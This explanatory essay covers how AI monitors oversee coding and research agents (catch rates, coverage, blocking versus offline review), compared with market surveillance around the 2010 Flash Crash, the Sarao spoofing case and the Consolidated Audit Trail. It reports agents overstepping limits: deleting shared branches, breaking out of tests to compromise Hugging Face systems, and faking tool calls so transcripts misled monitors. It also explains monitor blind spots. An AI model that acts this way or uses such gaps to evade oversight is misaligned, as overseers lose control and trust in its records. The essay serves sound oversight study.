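# Keeping AI monitors capable enough to oversee the agents they watch

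## What is an AI monitor, and when is it capable enough?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, often without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to fix a bug might spend hours opening files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a mild example. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks employees wanted, but it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked. The problem was the series of decisions more than any single one, so anyone checking on Claude would have needed the whole record.

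A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that reads what an agent does and flags what looks wrong. It reads a trajectory, which is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls (requests to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page) and results in one agent session. A trajectory may also contain the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Companies use AI for monitoring mostly because of the volume of agent activity. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026, according to figures from company reports collected in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). "Overseer" is a broader term for whoever or whatever is responsible for checking an agent, which may be a monitor, a human reviewer, a company team or a public body.

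### One coding session, from first command to human reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern matching the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

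Auto mode has a monitor check a command like that before it runs. Most steps don't go to the monitor, because they either change nothing, like reading files and searching text, or are easy to undo, like editing code inside the project. A deletion on a shared server does go to the monitor. The monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the system, first gives only a yes or no, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons in writing before making a decision. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the monitor to approve the command.

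Here the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone, so the monitor should block the deletion. The agent then receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

Other monitors output a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. A human operator picks a threshold, and anything that scores above it is flagged. The choice of threshold depends a lot on how many false alarms the reviewers can tolerate.

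Anthropic can also check an internal session a second time after it ends. Its April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes monitors that read a large sample of internal agent activity, this time including the chain of thought. A further stage filters out common false alarms, summarises what is left and passes the most worrying cases to researchers, who read about 50 trajectories a week. Pistillo and colleagues cite later figures showing that the monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. If researchers were still reading about 50 a week, they saw about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. This ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two numbers come from different reports and the filter puts the worst cases first.

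### Catch rate, false positives and coverage

A monitor's catch rate is the share of bad trajectories it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories it flags. Both rates can also be measured on single actions, as Anthropic did for auto mode. On 10,000 real commands from employees' sessions, the full two-pass monitor blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The first pass alone caught about 93% of those cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless commands. The second pass therefore removed most of the false alarms but let through some dangerous commands that the first had caught.

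Because harmful acts are rare, even a false positive rate of 0.4% can mean that most flags are false alarms. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with auto mode's rates would catch about eight of the ten and also flag about 400 harmless actions, so only about one flag in fifty would be real. In auto mode, a false alarm makes the agent retry once. Where a person has to read every flag, false alarms take up that person's time and probably make them trust the flags less.

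Another limitation of the 83% catch rate is that it leaves out dangerous acts that nobody noticed. Anthropic drew the 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something flagged it afterwards. Most published catch rates have a similar problem, because testers need to know which acts were bad and so use staged attacks or harms that have already come to light.

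Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. If harmful acts are spread evenly, the share caught overall is coverage times catch rate. For example, a monitor that reads half of all activity and catches 83% of the harmful acts it reads will catch about 42% of harmful acts overall. Often, though, harmful acts are not spread evenly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported less than 0.1% of its traffic as unmonitored. Yet OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

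Timing matters as much as any of these rates. Offline monitoring checks a trajectory after the agent has acted, while blocking monitoring checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it. An offline monitor can run slowly, use an expensive model and read the whole session, which makes it a reasonable choice for harms that someone can reverse. A blocking monitor delays the work and has to judge from what has happened so far. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had mostly run automated reviews of such tests afterwards, on a sample of transcripts. It has since built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

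### Four ways to fall short

Financial regulators have faced a version of this problem for longer than AI companies have. In high-frequency trading, automated programs compete to react within millionths of a second, while slower and less well-funded public bodies try to detect manipulation and explain disorder. The record goes back more than fifteen years and includes the Flash Crash of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) treats the crash as a forerunner of what AI trading agents could do to a market, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites later research which found that the fast algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. Trading programs also differ from AI agents. A trading program sends orders in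 a fixed format to an exchange that keeps its own record, whereas a coding agent can do almost anything a computer allows, sometimes including tampering with the record, so each lesson from markets needs to be checked before anyone applies it to AI.

Both fields show overseers falling short in skill, speed, information and resources.

| Shortfall | Example from trading | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
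| Skill: the overseer has the evidence and misjudges it | An examiner looks at a burst of cancelled orders and cannot tell manipulation from ordinary trading | The auto-mode monitor recognises a dangerous command but takes a vague request as consent to it (Anthropic) |
| Speed: the verdict comes too late | Regulators took months to explain a crash that lasted minutes | Anthropic produced training tasks for its models faster than its checks could vet them (Anthropic) |
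| Information: the evidence never arrives | In 2010 no single US database linked orders across all exchanges and brokers | In the Hugging Face incident agents faked their tool calls, so transcripts no longer matched their actions (Charnock and colleagues) |
| Resources: the overseer cannot afford the check | Trading firms pay for technology out of profits, while US market regulators depend on Congress for their budgets | The best monitors cost too much to run on everything, so developers often use cheaper ones for most traffic (Charnock and colleagues) |

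Distinguishing these shortages matters because they need different fixes. A more capable monitor helps with misjudged consent but does little about a faked transcript, which would mislead even an excellent monitor that had no other evidence. More money can pay for more monitors and reviewers, but it can't enable a person to approve thousands of commands a minute. One shortage can also look like another. When a company runs a weak monitor to save money, the monitor's misses look like a lack of capability, though the company may own a better model that it chose not to use. Public bodies tend to have several shortages at once. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly institutions, which governments struggle to provide.

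### Oversight needed, oversight possible, oversight done

An overseer can have the skill, time, information and money to check an agent's work and still not do it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) has clear terms for this. The paper is about AI systems that take over AI research, but its terms work for agents in general. It says an actor has oversight to the extent that it understands a process and exercises informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to supply it, including expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is demand minus the oversight actually achieved. The gap is not calculated from capacity because an organisation may leave capacity unused, to save money or out of negligence.

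Agents increase both the need for oversight and a company's capacity to provide it. They produce more code and run more experiments per hour, so there is more to review. If they speed up AI progress, they also raise the stakes of each decision about the next model. But agents leave far more detailed logs than human workers do, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that people would not accept. Chan and colleagues leave open which effect is larger and propose measurements to find out. One is to stage sabotage attempts and count how many the company's systems catch. They class this as a measure of capacity because a controlled test does not show how much oversight takes place on an ordinary day. Many published catch rates come from tests like this.

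Permission prompts show that an overseer with the power to stop dangerous actions can still fail to stop most of them. Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked its user to approve each risky command, so the user could read the command and stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which it had swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's monitor blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

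Anthropic was arguing for its own product here, and the testers were strangers in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. A developer guarding a live database would presumably look harder. Still, the decline over the session came from people getting tired of reading. A lack of skill would not easily explain it, because the commands were no subtler at the end than at the start.

Oversight can also fail after a monitor correctly flags a problem. Anthropic reports that when its automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

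### When is a monitor capable enough?

A monitor is capable enough when harmful acts are caught early enough, and often enough, for the harm at stake. This is close to how Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight: by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to ask whether a company would detect, escalate and review harmful behaviour quickly enough to prevent serious harm. On that reading the test applies to the whole chain, including the person who has to act on the flag. Roughly:

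harm that gets through = harmful acts × damage per act × (1 − coverage × catch rate × share of catches acted on in time)

A monitor that reads 90% of activity and catches 83% of the bad acts in it prevents about 37% of the harm if someone responds in time to half of the catches. That is much lower than the 83% that would appear in a report. The estimate multiplies the three rates, which assumes that harmful acts are spread evenly and do equal damage, so it is only a guide to what matters.

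What counts as "early enough" depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A review the next morning is soon enough if the deleted branches have a backup. But if an agent publishes a password, there may be only seconds to respond, which is too little time for an offline monitor, however capable.

"Often enough" depends on how many harmful steps the agent has to take. If a monitor catches each step with probability p, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A weak monitor that catches 30% of steps therefore has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. If the harm takes only a single irreversible act, a monitor with an 83% catch rate still misses it about one time in six. The 97% figure no longer holds if the agent finds a blind spot in the monitor, because it can then take all ten steps there.

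The test does not require the monitor to be as capable as the agent. It takes less skill to see that a command deletes shared work than to do the engineering that led up to the command. Anthropic already relies on this difference. The monitors in its April 2026 report ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and watched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as far ahead of its earlier models in autonomous research and engineering. The capability gap at which the catch rate becomes too low has to be measured, and it will probably be different for a crude deletion than for a subtle flaw in a research result. Matching the agent in every skill is also not sufficient, because a monitor cannot catch anything in sessions it never reads.

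The test leaves people to decide how much harm is tolerable. Chan and colleagues avoid fixing an absolute level of oversight demand because different actors would weigh safety against cost and speed differently. Anthropic similarly describes its own 17% miss rate as a large improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who read every command carefully. The company still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

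## How did market surveillance fall behind high-frequency trading?

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A trade happens when someone accepts a standing offer. High-frequency trading firms make money in two main ways. They post offers to both buy and sell and earn the small difference between the two prices, as human dealers used to. They also accept other people's offers whose prices have gone out of date before the owners can withdraw them.

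Taking out-of-date offers is almost purely a contest of speed. Suppose a firm in New York is offering shares at $100.00 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. In Chicago, the price of a futures contract on the same index jumps, and each share of the fund is now worth $100.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send messages to buy. They all saw the same public price at nearly the same moment, but the exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive succeeds and the rest fail. Economists call taking out-of-date offers in this way latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between a signal and the response to it.

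Firms cut that delay by renting space beside the exchange's computers, sending prices between cities by microwave and building their trading programs into hardware. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, told the Senate in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that many estimates put high-frequency trading at half of share volume or more. A single firm could make over a million trades a day. She also pointed out that every safety check a firm writes into its code slows the code down, so competition discourages such checks.

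For years nobody had a good measure of how often these races happen, because ordinary order-book data leave out failed messages, so they show only the winner of a race. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, including the failures, through a legal request. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

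The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest UK-listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of races. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. The average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake in stock markets worldwide is around $5 billion a year.

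No official can intervene in a trading contest that is over in ten microseconds. Investigators can still find misconduct afterwards, since they can spend a year studying a single recorded second. But they need detailed enough records and have to know what to look for.

### 6 May 2010, from 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Its order book held offers to buy about 100,000 contracts in the morning, but fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's speech about how the investigation worked, gives these figures.

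At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began using an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. It therefore sold faster when other traders passed contracts back and forth faster.

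By 2:40 buy orders had shrunk to 15,000 contracts. Over roughly the next four minutes they fell to about 1,000, and the price dropped by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading restarted, the price began to climb.

Many individual shares hit their lowest prices while the E-mini was recovering. Many trading firms had cut back or stopped trading as the market fell past their own limits on losses and price moves. Firms told the SEC they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data fault. Orders to sell at any available price then used up the remaining serious bids and reached placeholder bids of a cent, which nobody had expected to be filled. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) recount in *The Flash Crash* (a different paper with the same main title) that Accenture, a consulting company, traded at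 $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50.

More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below those securities' 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels. After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades.

### Why the explanation took almost five months

Two agencies had to investigate because the SEC oversees stocks and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. They published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the crash. Berman described it as facts and questions with no real explanation. The final report followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

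The CFTC had the futures data it needed within a few weeks, because every E-mini trade goes through the CME. The stock data took longer because trading had scattered across rival exchanges, private venues and brokers' own systems. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% in 2005 to 25% in 2009. Each exchange also kept its data in its own format. An SEC team began collecting the data in June and didn't have it all in one database until mid-August.

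Even then the SEC could not see who had submitted each order, where it went and what happened to it, because no complete record existed. Just matching a trade to the price quoted at that moment was difficult. People in the industry warned the SEC that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, so the team mostly worked minute by minute. A minute is six million times as long as a ten-microsecond race. Schapiro conceded to the Senate that surveillance technology had "not kept pace" with trading.

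The delay is weaker evidence of decline than it sounds, though, because explaining a crash had also taken months in 1987. US stocks fell 22.6% on 19 October that year, and the official account came out about three months later, in January 1988. Investigators then had one dominant exchange to study, where little more than 600 million shares had changed hands on the day of the crash. On 6 May 2010, 10.3 billion shares in the same group of stocks changed hands. Regulators had lost ground, since they now needed almost five months to explain a crash, but volume had grown about seventeenfold.

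The trading firms were confused as well, despite spending far more on technology. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market did not put up the roughly $25 million needed to buy them at the 23% discount. He wondered whether trading had become so fast and complex that only the most sophisticated firms could follow it.

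### What caused the crash?

The official report put most weight on the mutual fund's sell order, which arrived when buyers were already scarce. The timing seems to count against this explanation, since the fund sold about half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. Berman argued that the order worked indirectly, by changing how other traders behaved, and that this change took some minutes to spread through the E-mini market and then into stocks.

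Many people blamed high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, tested this with records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They searched more than 15,000 accounts for those that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, and labelled the 16 busiest of these high-frequency traders. Together these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The relation between their trading and the price did not change significantly as the price fell.

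According to that finding, high-frequency traders did nothing unusual that afternoon. But they usually avoid holding much for long, which is less reassuring. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as the price fell further. In stocks, Berman found that high-frequency firms took about as much from the pool of available offers as they put in. He thought they joined the selling as prices fell but did not start it.

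In April 2015, British police arrested a different suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of manipulation and of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. Sarao's program placed four to six very large sell orders at once, one price step apart, and kept them at least three or four steps above the cheapest offer. Other traders could see these orders but were unlikely to fill them.

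BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015) reproduces the prosecutors' description of one cycle of Sarao's trading on the morning of the crash. He placed four orders to sell a total of 2,100 contracts, moved them whenever the price moved, and cancelled them all within seven minutes without selling any of the contracts. Meanwhile the price fell by 0.39%, and he bought 1,606 contracts and sold 1,032 through other orders.

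He then ran a larger version for more than two hours before the crash. Its orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini book, and he changed them more than 19,000 times. He cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, though prosecutors say he kept using a second spoofing technique until 2:45.

Sarao's orders probably did not move the market enough to matter. An expert for the CFTC had argued that the imbalance they created might have contributed to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book at millisecond detail and found heavy selling interest building up far from the current price, as the government alleged. But when they measured how such distant orders affected later prices over several sample days, they found little or no effect. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, and found the data consistent with the official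 explanation of a large sell order in an unsettled market.

They also found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund were arriving later and later as the crash began, until some were 90 seconds old. Recovery started just after those trades began to be marked as late. They leave open whether stale prices scared traders off or the rush of trading caused the delays. They also concede that nobody can rule out that some trading programs were watching Sarao's distant orders and withdrew because of them.

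The sell order in a thin market remains the best-supported explanation of the crash. According to the CFTC (2016), Sarao later admitted the agency's allegations in a proposed settlement, including that he contributed to the conditions behind the crash. But a defendant settling a case has no special knowledge of what moved the whole market, so his case is much better evidence about surveillance than about what caused the crash.

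### How long it took to charge Sarao

The CFTC's announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* and Bloomberg reporting from 2015 supply most of the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2009 | Sarao modifies an off-the-shelf trading program to layer large sell orders |
| 2009 | CME notices him placing and cancelling large orders, and warns him |
| March 2010 | Sarao tells CME he was showing a friend what high-frequency traders do |
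| 6 May 2010 | The Flash Crash; CME sends him another message about placing orders in good faith |
| 30 September 2010 | SEC and CFTC staff publish their report, having not considered spoofing |
| 11 February 2015 | Prosecutors file a criminal complaint |
| 21 April 2015 | British police arrest Sarao, and the CFTC's case becomes public |
| 9 November 2016 | Sarao pleads guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing |

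The complaint came five years and eight months after he changed the software, and four years and nine months after the crash. The CFTC alleges that he used the layering program on more than 400 trading days between April 2010 and April 2015. He made about $40 million trading E-minis over that period.

CME, which polices its own markets under the CFTC's supervision, spotted Sarao in the first year, so a detection lag is only part of the explanation. The exchange had evidence and suspected him, but its response didn't make him stop. According to the complaint, Sarao told his broker that he had called CME and told its staff to "kiss my" (Bloomberg omitted the rest).

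Spoofing was also hard to prosecute. Traders often cancel orders, which is legal, so a prosecutor has to prove that the trader placed an order with no intention of trading. Congress did not ban spoofing by name until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Legal experts told the International Business Times that such cases take a great deal of time and staff, so proving the case took up some of the five years.

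The public agencies did not find Sarao through their own surveillance. A whistle-blower who had studied the crash brought his conduct to their attention, according to the whistle-blower's lawyer. The Justice Department then relied on an outside consulting group to audit his trading.

### What the SEC's new data system could see

After the crash, the SEC wanted to follow the stock market without spending a summer collecting files. It bought a system from Tradeworx, a trading-technology firm that worked with market data professionally. The Market Information Data Analytics System, or MIDAS, was running by 2013. FindKnowDo's *SEC Associate Director Gregg E. Berman Delivers Speech on Transformational Technologies* lists three uses for it: watching the market in real time, reconstructing events afterwards, and research to inform new rules.

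MIDAS gave the SEC a running record of the exchanges' order books, including new orders, cancellations and trades. Had it been operating on 6 May 2010, the SEC could have watched offers to buy disappear from one stock after another. Instead, the agency took until mid-August to assemble that data.

MIDAS had large gaps, however. Order-book feeds don't identify the trader behind an order, so an analyst who saw a suspicious burst of cancellations couldn't tell whether one firm or thirty had sent them. The feeds also omit failed messages, so the races that Aquilina and colleagues later measured in London would not show up in MIDAS data. And the SEC built the system for stocks, while Sarao traded futures. If MIDAS had existed in 2010, it would have done very little to catch him, though it would have helped a lot to explain how the crash spread through the stock market.

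### Speed, data and expertise

Regulators clearly lagged in 2010, but "lagged" covers several problems, and money for technology fixed some of them much better than others.

Market surveillance never became as fast as high-frequency trading. The delay didn't matter much for catching Sarao, who repeated the same scheme for years, but it mattered a great deal during the 2010 flash crash, when the useful response was CME's automatic five-second pause. Regulators have since relied on more automatic rules of that kind, starting with a pause for individual stocks that moved 10% in five minutes.

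The data gap narrowed a lot for stocks. MIDAS supplied the order books, and the Consolidated Audit Trail, which links orders across exchanges and brokers, later supplied much of the rest. Regulators made less progress in futures. In 2010 the CFTC had good data on the E-mini within weeks, but in 2015 it still wasn't monitoring all trading in the markets it oversaw, and most order data stayed with the exchanges.

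Investigators missed the spoofing mainly because they lacked expertise. Andrei Kirilenko, a former CFTC economist, told Bloomberg that the 2010 study rested mostly on completed trades, in which a cancelled order leaves no trace. But James Moser, the agency's acting chief economist at the time, said in Treasury & Risk's *Trading Abuses Go Unpunished* (2015) that investigators had the entire order book from CME and did not look for spoofing because they weren't thinking about it. Staff weren't used to order-book data and phoned CME daily to ask how to interpret it.

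Both accounts can be true. Berman confirms that the CFTC used the full order book to measure how many buyers remained. The agency's research on who was trading used only completed trades, timestamped to the nearest second. Neither analysis linked cancelled orders to the traders who placed them.

Figures in the criminal complaint suggest that a very simple analysis might have flagged Sarao's trading. On the day of the crash, he modified orders covering more than 20 million contracts, with a contract counted each time he changed an order that included it. Everyone else in the E-mini market combined modified fewer than 19 million. Anyone with CME's message records, which identified accounts, could have ranked traders by contracts modified and found that one trader in London accounted for more than half the total. That would not have proved intent, but it would have been a very good reason to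 investigate further.

Mathematical Investor's *Lessons from the “Flash Crash” regulatory fiasco* (2015) points out that academic researchers outside government had described the order imbalance soon after the crash. They couldn't trace it to anyone because the law barred the CFTC from disclosing the data field that identifies who placed each order. Officials could ask for the names, but they suspected the wrong thing. An AI monitor could fail in much the same way if it received a complete trajectory but its instructions described the wrong kind of misconduct.

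Expertise had improved by 2015, but this was at least five years after Sarao automated spoofing. The CFTC's head of enforcement knew by then that spoofing was common, with several complaints arriving every week. The agency had reviewed how two of CME's exchanges handled it, counted ten spoofing investigations there in a year, and told the exchanges to keep developing ways to detect it. Private firms had begun to sell software that displayed orders to the millisecond.

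### Was it enough to catch spoofers eventually?

A defender of the regulators could argue that late detection worked. The order records survived, Sarao pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The market recovered within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled the worst trades. If Aldrich and colleagues are right, arresting him in 2009 would probably not have prevented the crash. Michael Coscia, the only other person to face criminal spoofing charges by April 2015, had traded illegally for three months in 2011 and made nearly $1.6 million. Prosecutors charged him about three years later. Both men had kept doing the same thing on an exchange that recorded every message, so investigators could take years and still catch them.

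This is a reasonable defence for harms that money can repair, but a much weaker claim about how well surveillance worked. Two criminal cases in five years, against several complaints a week, suggest that most spoofers had little to fear. *Delayed flash crash arrest may herald future spoofing detection woes* (Miedema and Saphir, 2015) reported the delay in arresting Sarao as a warning about future cases. Court cases also don't show how many spoofers went uncaught, and catch rates for AI monitors have the same gap. Most people who traded against Sarao's false signals on those 400 days never learned of it, so few could have asked for their money back.

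Later cases support both sides. In 2020 JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and US Treasury markets. The penalty was far bigger than any in the Sarao case and showed that the authorities could now pursue a major bank, but the spoofing had gone on for about eight years.

By the mid-2020s, regulators had begun to worry about trading systems that learn their own strategies. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that such systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Better data would help regulators with some of these problems, but proving intent could become harder. Sarao had modified his software to keep large orders just far enough from the market price to avoid being filled, and prosecutors could cite that design as evidence of intent. A model that learned the same tactic by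 trial and error would contain no such instruction, and its owner might not know what it was doing.

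## What did it take to build a complete audit trail for US markets?

An audit trail is a record that lets an investigator work out who did what, and in what order. For US stocks and options, the main one is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of reports on each order from the brokers and exchanges that handle it. The stock and options exchanges own it jointly with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers. The SEC proposed the database twenty days after the Flash Crash, and its owners took until 2024 to finish it.

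Regulators already had several kinds of record in 2010, but none followed an order from start to finish. For decades they had sent brokers questionnaires printed on blue paper. The electronic version, which dates from the late 1980s and is still called electronic blue sheets, covers completed trades but not cancelled orders. Nasdaq shares got their own order record after a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and options got one after a settlement in 2000. Combining these sources was slow and error-prone, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

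### What the database records

A broker or exchange has to report to the CAT when it receives an order, passes it on, changes it, cancels it or completes it. The database covers listed shares, listed options and shares that trade outside the exchanges. It doesn't cover futures, so even today it wouldn't contain the E-mini orders that Navinder Sarao placed.

Each report identifies the firm that sent it and includes that firm's own number for the order. When one broker passes an order to another, both report the handover, and the central system matches the two reports. It repeats this for each handover until the chain runs from the customer to the final trade or cancellation, then gives the whole chain a single order number.

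The CAT also gives each customer an ID. The database was originally going to collect Social Security numbers, but now the broker converts the number into a code before reporting it, and an isolated part of the CAT converts that code into the customer ID. The same person should get the same ID at every broker, so an analyst can follow someone's trading across ten brokers without knowing their name. This works less well for foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and end up with several IDs.

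Every report also needs a timestamp, and firms' clocks are never perfectly synchronized. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), a rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would make firms keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. The limit would be one second for clocks used only for orders handled by hand and for allocation reports. Two clocks that both met the 50-millisecond limit could still differ by 100 milliseconds, ten thousand times the ten-microsecond margin that often separated winners from losers in the London trading races. Timestamps from two firms can't show which of them acted first in a race, though an exchange can still establish the sequence of messages on its own system. The chain of order numbers doesn't depend on clocks, so these differences don't affect it.

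### Following one order

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares on a Monday. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges.

| What happens | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The customer places the order for 500 shares | Broker A |
| Broker A sends the order to Broker B | Brokers A and B |
| Broker B sends 300 shares to Exchange X and 200 to Exchange Y | Broker B and both exchanges |
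| Exchange X finds a seller for the 300 shares | Exchange X |
| Broker B cancels the other 200 shares | Broker B and Exchange Y |

The double reports let the system catch mistakes. If Exchange Y reports an order that Broker B did not report, one of them has made an error or left something out. Trading firms have asked the SEC to drop some of these reports as duplicates, which would save money but remove part of the check.

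The five steps might take less than a second, but regulators wait most of a week for the finished record. Firms must report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, and by noon they get notice of any errors the system has found. Regulators can see raw data by 8 a.m. on the second day. Firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on the third day, and the complete, linked version is due by 8 a.m. on the sixth day.

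Regulators can't use the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to stop a crash because of its six-day delay, but it is very good for explaining one. After the Flash Crash, the SEC took more than three months to get even its stock data in one place.

The system handled 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day. At that scale, even a small proportion of late reports is a very large number. FINRA penalised one broker, Instinet, for reporting at least 26 billion events late between November 2020 and December 2022. These were about 8% of the events it had to report in that period, according to the settlement cited in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners* (Berry and Coleman, 2026).

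### Why it took fourteen years

The SEC adopted Rule 613, the legal basis for the CAT, in July 2012. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for the database, so competing companies with different computer systems had to agree on the details. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, more than six years after it proposed the rule, and only then could anyone start building to an approved design.

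The group first hired Thesys Technologies to build the system. The exchanges missed the November 2017 deadline for starting their own reports. In early 2019, the group replaced Thesys with FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary that still runs the database.

The SEC did not agree until March 2020 that the CAT could identify customers without collecting their Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In April it allowed brokers to start reporting in five phases instead of all at once. FINRA shut down the older record for stocks in September 2021, after deciding that the CAT's data was reliable enough to replace it.

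Berry and Coleman date the first collection of customers' personal information to March 2023. On 15 July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the whole system was in place. Less than seven months later, the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for US customers, information that the system's designers had spent years arguing over. In January 2026 the SEC approved deleting the details already collected.

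The technology was difficult, but much of the delay came from having the regulated companies design the system together. The SEC chose this approach because the exchanges and FINRA police their own markets and would be using the data. But the exchanges had little to gain commercially from finishing quickly.

### Why it cost so much

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the audit trail to cost between $37.5 million and $65 million to build and at most about $55 million a year to run. It ended up costing $518 million to build and nearly $200 million a year to run, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

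Much of the rise in running costs came from trading volume. The 2016 plan assumed about 58 billion records a day, roughly a tenth of what arrived in 2024. Options contributed a lot to the growth because a single company's shares can have hundreds of options, and firms may update their quotes on all of them whenever the share price moves. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of options quotes in the public price feed rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

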